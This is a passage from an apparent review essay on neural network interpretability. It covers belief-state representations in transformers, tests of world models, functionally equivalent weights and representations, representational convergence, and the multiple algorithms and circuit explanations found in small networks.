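One of the sources Shai and colleagues used had three hidden states. A distribution over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the belief states for this source form a fractal inside it. The regression recovered the fractal from the network's last layer. When they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not always produce a fractal. But for this source, the distances between next-token predictions closely followed the distances between belief states, so the network might have been representing only those predictions.

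The XOR source separates these possibilities because many of its 36 belief states, which include all the ways of being unsure about the position in the cycle, give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented such states differently. They measured the distance between the network's representations for each pair of states. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), whereas distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

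The regression failed on every single layer of the XOR network, including the last. It worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. The failure at the last layer makes sense, because that layer's vector is used only to predict the next token. Later tokens draw on the earlier layers through attention, so the network can drop a distinction at the last layer and still use it for later predictions. Joining the layers gives the regression more numbers, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. However, the fit improved during training as the network's predictions did, which would be surprising if the extra numbers alone explained it.

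A network can predict this source perfectly without encoding belief states in a way that linear regression can find. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves the XOR task perfectly, but its activations do not represent the belief states linearly. The linear encoding therefore shows what training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether their networks used the representations they found, which a good linear readout cannot establish by itself.

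Later work by the same group helps explain how networks compute these states. Bayes' rule takes in tokens one after another, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the attention step in a one-layer transformer made a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. The corrections shrank exponentially with distance. Their sum produced a different fractal from the ideal one, so the network did not yet have the ideal belief state in this form after the attention step. The small network that follows attention then converted this fractal into the ideal pattern.

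The text determines a summary of the possible futures, and hidden states are one way of describing that summary. It is therefore also not quite right to say that these networks represent probabilities of hidden states. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same text. For instance, one could split a state into two copies that behave identically, and no reader could learn which copy the source was in. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sources that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce. A few numbers are still enough to predict these sources, but they are not probabilities of hidden states. Transformers and recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, both learned this compact summary.

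Two encodings of the same information can also support identical predictions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent sources, running in parallel, into single tokens. A network could track every combination of the five, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each source separately, which takes 10. Both methods predict equally well, so the researchers had to examine the network's activations to tell which one it used. Eleven dimensions held 95% of the activations' variation, indicating separate tracking, since tracking every combination would have needed 135. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, separate tracking lost useful information, but the networks still adopted it early in training. At higher noise levels, the networks later used more dimensions and predicted better.

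### Models trained on natural text

The early experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, but nobody can list the hidden states behind English. Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding a hidden state to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it by adding one of eight vectors to its activations at each token. The program kept the same vector for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal reader who knew the switching rule and the steered model's probabilities.

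The regression gave an R² of 0.49 in the best layer. It identified the active vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for random guessing. But on the same documents, a second transformer gave an R² of 0.41, even though it was trained on text that jumped between the eight vectors at random. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognizing the current vector by its effects on the text. Only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the first network had learned how the hidden state moves.

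Models trained on real text can also estimate simple hidden quantities from a prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, an open-weight language model, long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the curve, and its activations lay on smooth curved surfaces that corresponded to the curve's mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean followed quickly. Its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle, as expected if the model had become less certain about its input.

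Evidence from ordinary prose is much weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, the shapes that probability distributions over a few states would form. Five of the 13 candidates predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of the three randomly assembled controls did. One of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person, also had the highest score when Levinson steered the model along it. That candidate passed the prediction test near the corners of its triangle but failed in the interior, where a state of real uncertainty would lie. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

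### Testing for a world model

Outputs can also show whether a network has learned the states of a source with known rules. Games and street maps, for example, can each be written as a *deterministic finite automaton*, a set of states with rules for which tokens are allowed in each state and which state comes next. The Myhill–Nerode theorem plays the role here that causal states play for probabilities. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is allowed from one and forbidden from the other.

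Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use the theorem to criticize a common test that checks only whether a network's next token is legal. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

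Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. In the compression test, two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. In the distinction test, two sequences that lead to different states should differ in the continuations they allow. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and applied both tests, counting a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

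A network trained on shortest taxi routes almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, it allowed the same continuations only about 10% of the time, and it found just 20% of the continuations that should distinguish one state from another. The 10% figure is stronger evidence of a bad internal map, because the shortest way onward does not depend on how the taxi reached the intersection. The 20% figure is weaker evidence, because even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would rule out legal detours and so miss many of the distinguishing continuations.

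The network's mistakes made it poor at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. A network trained on random walks handled detours far better and scored almost perfectly on the distinction test, but it still failed the compression test half the time. Eight language models current in 2024 showed a similar pattern on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but usually failed to treat two sets of clues alike when both allowed the same seating arrangements.

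A failure of compression means that a network has two predictive states for a single state of the world. The extra distinction affects the network's outputs, so a tester can find it without looking inside. A linear classifier trained on the shortest-route network's activations could identify the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time, but the network's continuations did not consistently depend on the taxi's location.

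Further training can provide another test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network to predict planetary orbits accurately, then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict gravitational forces. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of solar systems. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to generalize as if different boards were the same when they had the same legal next moves. Because this method retrains the network, it tests more than the function the network currently computes.

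### The source of a text and the world it describes

The experiments on activations show networks estimating the state of whatever produces their input. If such an estimate guides a network's predictions, it could count under the provisional definition as a belief about the source, though not necessarily about anything the text describes. In Jerpelea's experiment, the hidden state was the vector that steered the writing, and the documents were not about that vector. The random numbers in Llama's prompts did not describe anything.

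Ordinary text usually comes from a person, and predicting it well means tracking what that person thinks, right or wrong. A network that has read half an essay by someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital should predict that the writer will keep calling it the capital, whether or not the network represents Canberra as the real one. Simplex (2025), the research organization behind much of the work on belief states, gives a similar account of learning from a prompt, in which a model trained on text from many sources has to infer both which source is active and what state that source is in.

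Facts about the world explain much of what people write. Most writers get Australia's capital right, so a network that represented the real capital could predict what many of them write. This is a good reason to expect networks to have some representation of the world, but accurate predictions of accurate text cannot confirm it. The taxi directions come closer to a test because they refer to real streets. But every route in the training data followed the map, so a network that had learned where the streets go would make the same predictions as one that had learned only which directions people give. Telling them apart would require directions from someone whose map was wrong, and a way to decide when the output reflected the network's own beliefs about the streets and when it only predicted the writer's.

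## Different weights and representations that compute the same function

Some differences in weights that leave a network's function unchanged have no effect on anything the network does, now or later, much like renaming the variables in a program. Others preserve its current outputs but change how it learns, how well it withstands damage, or what an observer can read from its activations.

### Swapping and rescaling neurons

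Most exact results about weights concern networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two such neurons:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(x − 1).

For x = 2, the first neuron contributes 4 and the second contributes 3, so the output is 7. Swapping the neurons changes only the order of the sum. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its contribution becomes 0.2 · ReLU(10x), which is still 4 for x = 2. Rescaling by any positive factor c leaves the contribution unchanged for every x, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). If the neuron has a bias, its bias must also be multiplied by c.

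Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, define these operations for ReLU networks of any depth. Every hidden neuron has its own scaling factor, so a network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand independent ways to change its weights without changing its function.

### When the function determines the weights

In the two-neuron example, only swaps and rescalings change the weights without changing f. The graph of f is flat up to x = 0, has a slope of 2 from there to x = 1, and has a slope of 5 after that. Each bend is where a neuron switches on, and the change in slope equals the product of that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

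Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that larger networks can be identifiable in the same sense. Every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has some weight settings that the function determines up to swaps and rescalings. This remains true after any small enough change to those weights. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, so the theorem does not imply that most settings of the weights are identifiable. Stock and Gribonval cite a practical attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovers a remote model's weights, to the precision of computer arithmetic, from its outputs on carefully chosen inputs.

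Other ambiguities arise when neurons cancel each other. We could add 7 · ReLU(x + 4) − 7 · ReLU(x + 4) to the example, and the two new neurons would together add zero to the output for every input, whatever incoming weights and bias they shared. Theiss and colleagues call such a set of neurons a zero group.

A network with a zero group has more neurons than it needs, which suggests that ambiguities of this kind would disappear if we removed the spare ones. They don't always. The function

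ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat everywhere else. It has two bends, so one neuron could not compute it. But

ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1

is the same function, and no swap or positive rescaling turns one version into the other, because the neurons respond on opposite sides of their bends. Grillo and Montúfar show that deeper networks can have a whole continuum of extra solutions even when no smaller version of the architecture could compute the function. One architecture can have some weight settings that are identifiable and others with this additional freedom.

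### Two sibling detectors

Functionally equivalent models can also differ in which regularities their design guarantees. Suppose a model has to judge from two photographs whether the children in them are siblings. It turns the photographs into vectors u and v and computes a score,

y(u, v) = uᵀAv,

where A is a table of weights and a higher score means that the children are more likely to be siblings. If each vector has two numbers, this is

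y(u, v) = A₁₁u₁v₁ + A₁₂u₁v₂ + A₂₁u₂v₁ + A₂₂u₂v₂.

The order of the photographs should not matter, since being siblings is mutual. The score therefore has to be symmetric, which requires A₁₂ = A₂₁. Model 1 stores all four entries and can learn to make these two equal. Model 2 stores only three numbers and uses one of them for both A₁₂ and A₂₁, so it is symmetric whatever it learns.

Suppose A₁₂ and A₂₁ are both 1 in each model and the other entries match, so the models give the same score to every pair of photographs. Each model is then trained for one step on the pair u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), whose score is A₁₂. The target score is 2, and the error measure and step size (0.1) are those from the first section's example. In Model 1, the step raises A₁₂ to 1.1 and leaves A₂₁ at 1, so the pair scores 1.1 in this order and 1.0 in the other. In Model 2, it raises the shared number to 1.1, so the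 pair scores 1.1 in both orders.

The two models were functionally equivalent at the start, but training changed them differently. Model 1's symmetry depended on two separate weights having the same value, so a single example was enough to break it. Training on the pair in both orders would preserve the symmetry, but the models' outputs would still differ. If one step adds up the errors from both orders, Model 1 scores 1.1 each way and Model 2 scores 1.2, because both examples change the same parameter in Model 2.

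### How much a function constrains a representation

The sibling detectors have no hidden layer. In networks that do, changing the weights can also change the representation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how far this can go in two-layer linear networks, a simple case. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, with hidden activations h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ undoes Q, but the hidden activations become Qh.

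Researchers often summarize a representation by how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, measured by their inner product. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have an inner product of 0. The matrix

Q = [1 1; 0 1]

leaves the first at (1, 0) and moves the second to (1, 1), so the inner product becomes 1. The two inputs now look related, although the network treats them exactly as before. If Q were a rotation, all the inner products would stay the same.

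Braun and colleagues studied a network that had to assign items to their places in a hierarchy, and found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. Conversely, two networks can share W₁, and therefore every hidden activation, but compute different functions because their W₂ differs.

Requiring the network to cope with noisy inputs does not remove the freedom, because the effect of such noise depends only on the product W₂W₁. Good performance on new data does not remove it either. Noise in the weights does. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so the damage is smallest when both are small. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

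‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

the sum of the squared hidden activations for the training inputs X and the squared output weights. All the solutions that minimize this sum have the same pattern of similarities, which the training data determines. The network from the first section that computed a × b × x shows why equivalent weights can differ in this respect. If noise adds 0.1 to b, the output changes by 0.1x when a = 1 but by x when a = 10.

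Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognize handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. This is only sample equivalence, and only for the chosen digit, since the probabilities could change. But duplicating neurons, rescaling them and adding neurons with zero outgoing weights all preserve the function exactly, and these changes also greatly altered the similarities between activations. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original.

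Theiss and colleagues developed a general theory for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They show that the symmetries in their catalogue affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The more spare neurons a network has, the more these operations can change the similarities between its activations for different inputs, up to a limit that does not depend on what the network computes. In ReLU networks, when the number of test inputs is no greater than the number of dimensions in each input, the correlation between these similarities and any reference pattern can almost always come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. With 100 test inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough for this. A close match between a network's similarities and those in a brain recording is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the two compute the same thing.

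These constructions show which weights and representations can compute a function, but training may produce very different ones. Theiss and colleagues prove that choosing the equivalent weights with the smallest sum of squares can restore a unique pattern of similarities, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Training often penalizes large weights, and gradient descent may favour small ones even without a penalty. The digit network was trained from small initial weights, and its similarities reflected the digit classes before it was rearranged.

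### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that compute nearly the same function but were produced differently. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into standard layers without altering its computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture and random initial weights, to reproduce the skull.

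Since positions are the only inputs, the picture shows the network's behaviour on every pixel, and a similar picture can show the behaviour of any single neuron. The two skulls look the same, but the pictures of the neurons differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the symmetry emerges only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle a single concept, and entangled because those pieces also interfere with unrelated ones.

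They also varied individual weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions that usually broke the symmetry. The sibling detectors differ in a similar way. The evolved network draws both halves of the skull largely with the same weights, so a change to one half tends to carry over to the other, whereas the trained network's halves match without this sharing.

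Kumar and colleagues say they selected the paper's examples to show each network at its best while remaining representative, and they published the full set. They describe the two skulls as "effectively identical", which is weaker than functional equivalence. A critic might also object that orderly features would appear if one looked at the right combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. Kumar and colleagues reply that changing the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of units, also distorted the trained skull but kept the evolved one meaningful.

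Whether gradient descent is the cause is less clear. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset its other weights to random values and trained them with a standard gradient method. Some neurons developed symmetric patterns. They also measured the share of a network's nonzero weights that they could disturb, one at a time, without preventing an AI model that reads images from recognizing the object. On three Picbreeder images, the evolved networks scored between 0.57 and 0.86. The best gradient-trained networks, pruned by removing neurons with similar activations, scored between 0.18 and 0.28. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0.

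The architecture therefore explains some of the difference, but a large gap remains. The score is also an imperfect measure of organization. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes how much a disturbance of fixed size affects the output, so two ReLU networks that compute the same function could get different scores.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes a method that makes gradient descent produce more regular representations. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and the main network is penalized for activations that are hard to reconstruct. When a network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the penalty made its neurons much more orderly and left its output almost the same. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Networks often memorize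 the training examples for such a task long before they can solve new ones, and the penalty cut the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems by a factor of about 12. These results are good evidence that fractured representations are avoidable, but weaker evidence that they harm a network that has already learned its task, because the penalty was active throughout training and could have helped in other ways.

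### What identical probabilities reveal about the last layer

Outputs constrain the last layer of a language model much more than these examples might suggest. Roeder and colleagues proved, as mentioned in the first section, that models with identical output probabilities have final vectors that match up to an invertible linear transformation.

The proof is short. Suppose the final vectors in both models contain d numbers. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, s and t, depends only on the difference between their scores, g(s) · f(x) and g(t) · f(x). If the models agree on every probability, then

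(g(s) − g(t)) · f(x) = (g′(s) − g′(t)) · f′(x),

where the primes mark the second model. Each pair of tokens gives one equation of this kind. If d pairs have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, meaning that none is a combination of the others, we can solve the equations to get

f′(x) = C f(x),

with the same invertible matrix C for every text x.

The *diversity condition* is that those d pairs exist. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its final vectors contain only around a thousand numbers. The condition also rules out the idle neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. If the last layer contained one, every token's vector would have a zero in that position, and the differences could not span all d dimensions. When the condition holds, every direction in the final vector affects the probability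 of some token, so the last layer cannot hold a truth signal that doesn't influence the output.

A linear readout that works on one model's final vectors therefore has an exact counterpart for the other's. Distances and angles between vectors can still differ, as they did under the matrix Q above. The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, where two models could compute the same final vector in different ways.

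The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, and close ones are not always enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' final vectors can be far from any linear match even when their probabilities are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

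Nielsen and colleagues' construction works because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose two image classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 0.98 for the same picture. One gives "dog" 0.019 and "truck" 0.001, and the other gives the reverse. Their divergence is about 0.053. If both raise "cat" to 0.9998 and split the rest in the same proportions, the divergence falls to about 0.0005. But one classifier still gives "dog" a higher probability than "truck" and the other does the opposite, which can reflect a difference in how they arrange the classes internally. The construction rearranges the classes in this way and increases the confidence without moving the final vectors, so the representations stay just as different while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

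They found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where some models performed about equally well but had quite different representations. They also defined a stricter distance, based on log probabilities, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations. Comparing only the top answers, or even the likely ones, can therefore miss output differences that reveal different representations.

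### Whether trained models converge

Models trained separately are not functionally equivalent, but they might still arrive at similar representations because they learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, as models improve, their representations should approach an ideal one that reflects the statistical structure of the world, whether the models process images or text. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

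*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. How much models appear to converge also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger models can seem more alike by chance. Many measures give unrelated representations higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from.

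Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how high the scores still were. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations. It remained for a measure that counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours for each, unrelated models would share 1% of neighbours on average. The models agreed increasingly on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

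In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison mixes up two questions, because the neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, whereas the other measures are global and depend on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the items into a single tree with the smallest total length and counts the links that two models' trees share. Agreement on these links also tended to rise with the models' capacity, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When they required the distances to match as well, the trend flattened both locally and globally. Models therefore seem more likely to converge on which items belong together across the whole representation than on its exact geometry.

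Similar representations do not guarantee similar answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that their representations were more similar on problems most of them got wrong (0.897 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on problems most got right (0.830). Mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. These figures need caution because they come from one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues criticize. In a control, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so high similarity on this measure can arise without learning. But the gap between hard and easy problems also appeared with a nearest-neighbour measure.

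One explanation for convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which leaves more capable models less room to differ. Theiss and colleagues reply that a network with enough spare neurons can vary its representation just as widely on a hard task as on an easy one. If models do converge, something besides the function must be narrowing the options, such as training that favours small weights or similar training data. Even models that place the same concepts near each other could hold different beliefs. Two models could both place Canberra close to Sydney and Melbourne but disagree about which is the capital.

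### Relabellings and differences with consequences

The table compares networks that currently compute the same function. "Readout" means a linear readout trained on one network's hidden activations and applied to the other's.

| Difference | Further training | Noise in the weights | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | Same | Same | Works once its weights are swapped to match |
| Hidden layer of a linear network rotated | Same under plain gradient descent | Same on average | Works once rotated to match |
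| ReLU neuron rescaled | Differs under plain gradient descent | Differs | Works once rescaled to match |
| Neuron with zero outgoing weights added | Can differ, because training can put the neuron to use | Can differ | May find information that the other network's layer lacks |
| Symmetry built in or learned | Differs | Can break the learned symmetry only | No hidden layer in the example |

Swapping neurons is a mere relabelling by every test in the table, but rotation is a mere relabelling only for some training methods. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its steps depend on how the axes are oriented. The training method matters for rescaling too. Stock and Gribonval describe Path-SGD, which is designed to account for the fact that rescaling leaves the function unchanged. Whether two networks will learn alike therefore depends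 on the training method as well as on their weights.

Braun and colleagues trained a linear readout on a network's hidden activations, then let the network's weights drift among settings that solved the same task. The readout soon failed, but the network's own output layer was still using the information, with weights that had changed to match the new activations. Someone who saw only the readout fail might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the information.

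The two skull networks are harder to classify. Varying their weights shows that they differ in robustness. Kumar and colleagues expect them to also learn differently, because learning moves a network to nearby weights, and most of the trained network's nearby weights spoil the picture. But gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error, rather than to a random nearby setting. A more direct test would train both networks on the same altered skull, perhaps with a wider mouth, and compare how quickly each learned it and whether the skull's two sides still matched.

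## Different algorithms and circuits behind the same behaviour

Swapping neurons changes a network's weights but not the steps by which it reaches an answer. Networks that behave alike can also differ in those steps. Explaining two networks differently is not enough to show that they differ, because a single network could have several explanations that all pass researchers' tests, and these may be different descriptions of the same algorithm.

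### Adding on a clock face

The standard example of different algorithms for one task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 3 + 5 = 8 and 10 + 10 = 8. Small networks trained on this task usually learn to place the numbers around a circle in their activations. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two ways in which trained networks get from these positions to the sum. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles. For 3 + 5 this gives 240°, the position of 8. The network has to multiply coordinates to do this, because

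cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points, which needs no multiplication. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies at an angle of 120°. For 10 + 10, the midpoint is the point for 10, at 300°, directly across the circle. A single line through the centre passes through both of these midpoints and those of all other pairs that sum to 8. Each sum has its own line, and together the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza.

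Averaging works less well when the numbers are far apart on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers instead of 12, and because 59 is odd, no two are exactly opposite. Their networks also used several circles that arranged the numbers in different orders, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be closer together on another.

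The difference shows in the outputs. If neighbouring numbers on a circle are θ apart, the clock algorithm gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(θ(a + b − c)),

and the pizza algorithm gives it

|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the extra factor shrinks as a and b move apart. On the 12-hour clock it is 0.87 for 3 + 5 and 0.5 for 2 + 6, although both sums are 8. A clock network and a pizza network can therefore give the same answer to all 3,481 possible questions about 59 numbers but assign those answers different probabilities, so they are not functionally equivalent. Someone who sees those probabilities can look for the difference without examining the network's internals, and Zhong and colleagues used it as one of their tests.

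Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue that these are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify any whole number from 0 to 14 by its remainders when divided by 3 and 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle favours a group of candidate answers, and only the correct sum is in every circle's group.

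Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on how finely we define "algorithm". Both combine evidence from several circles in the same way, but they use different arithmetic on each circle. The coarser description better explains why such different networks all succeed at the task, while the finer one better predicts when a network will be less confident.

### Two routes to one fact

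A language model can also use two methods at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One route went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another went directly from Dallas to Austin. They traced these routes in a simplified substitute for the model, which captures only part of its computation, and then checked them by changing activations in the model itself. When they replaced the activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the two-step route contributed to the answer even though the direct route was available.

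A model with only the direct association could give the same answer to this question. If the prompt included the claim that Texas had moved its capital to Houston, the two-step route would favour Houston, while the direct association would still favour Austin. This resembles the contrast between stored and derived beliefs, except that here one model both stores the answer and derives it.

### Many explanations of a tiny network

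The other kind of claim, that one network has many explanations, is easiest to examine in a network small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. They asked which logical operations the network used to compute the answer, and where it performed them.

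Researchers can first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that they propose is responsible for a behaviour, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a boundary and treating activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. They accepted an interpretation if its gates were consistent from layer to layer.

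A neuron can be interpreted as two different logic gates, depending on where the boundary between 0 and 1 is set. In a second XOR network, a first-layer neuron acts as NAND, which is 0 only when both bits are 1, if the boundary is at −0.003. If the boundary is at 0.321, it acts as NOR, which is 1 only when both bits are 0. Presumably the neuron's activation falls as more of the bits are 1, so the lower boundary separates two 1s from the other inputs, while the higher one separates two 0s. A neighbouring neuron has the same ambiguity. In half of one circuit's 24 valid interpretations, the first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other half they are swapped.

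Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. This relies on *causal abstraction*, a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on each have matching effects. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. We guess that a particular neuron holds the value of "A or B". To test this, we run the network on a source input, say (0, 1), and record that neuron's activation. We then run the network on a base input, (0, 0), but overwrite the neuron with the recorded value. In the algorithm, the same swap makes "A or B" true and leaves "A and B" false, so the network should output 1 if the guess is right.

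*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s **1**[N(b, s) = A(b, s)].

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the sums run over every base b and source s. N(b, s) and A(b, s) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and **1**[…] is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 swaps for each variable. An IIA of 1 means every swap had the predicted effect.

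Neither approach led to a unique explanation of the first network.

| Question | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| Which gates does a given circuit contain? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm matches the network? | Both of the two candidates tested |
| Where is a given algorithm? | Several places; 159 mappings for the two algorithms together |

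These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. In the second network, four of the 56 logical formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had a perfect IIA. One is "A or B, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same computation with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged at two neurons. The other two add a redundant step. All four amount to "at least one, but not both", so they seem too similar to count as four algorithms. The disagreement about location is more substantial, because either of two neurons could hold the value of "A or B".

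Larger networks had many more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, probably because a single simple task leaves much of the network unconstrained. Language models may therefore have fewer valid explanations, since they learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s.

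### Matching any network to any algorithm

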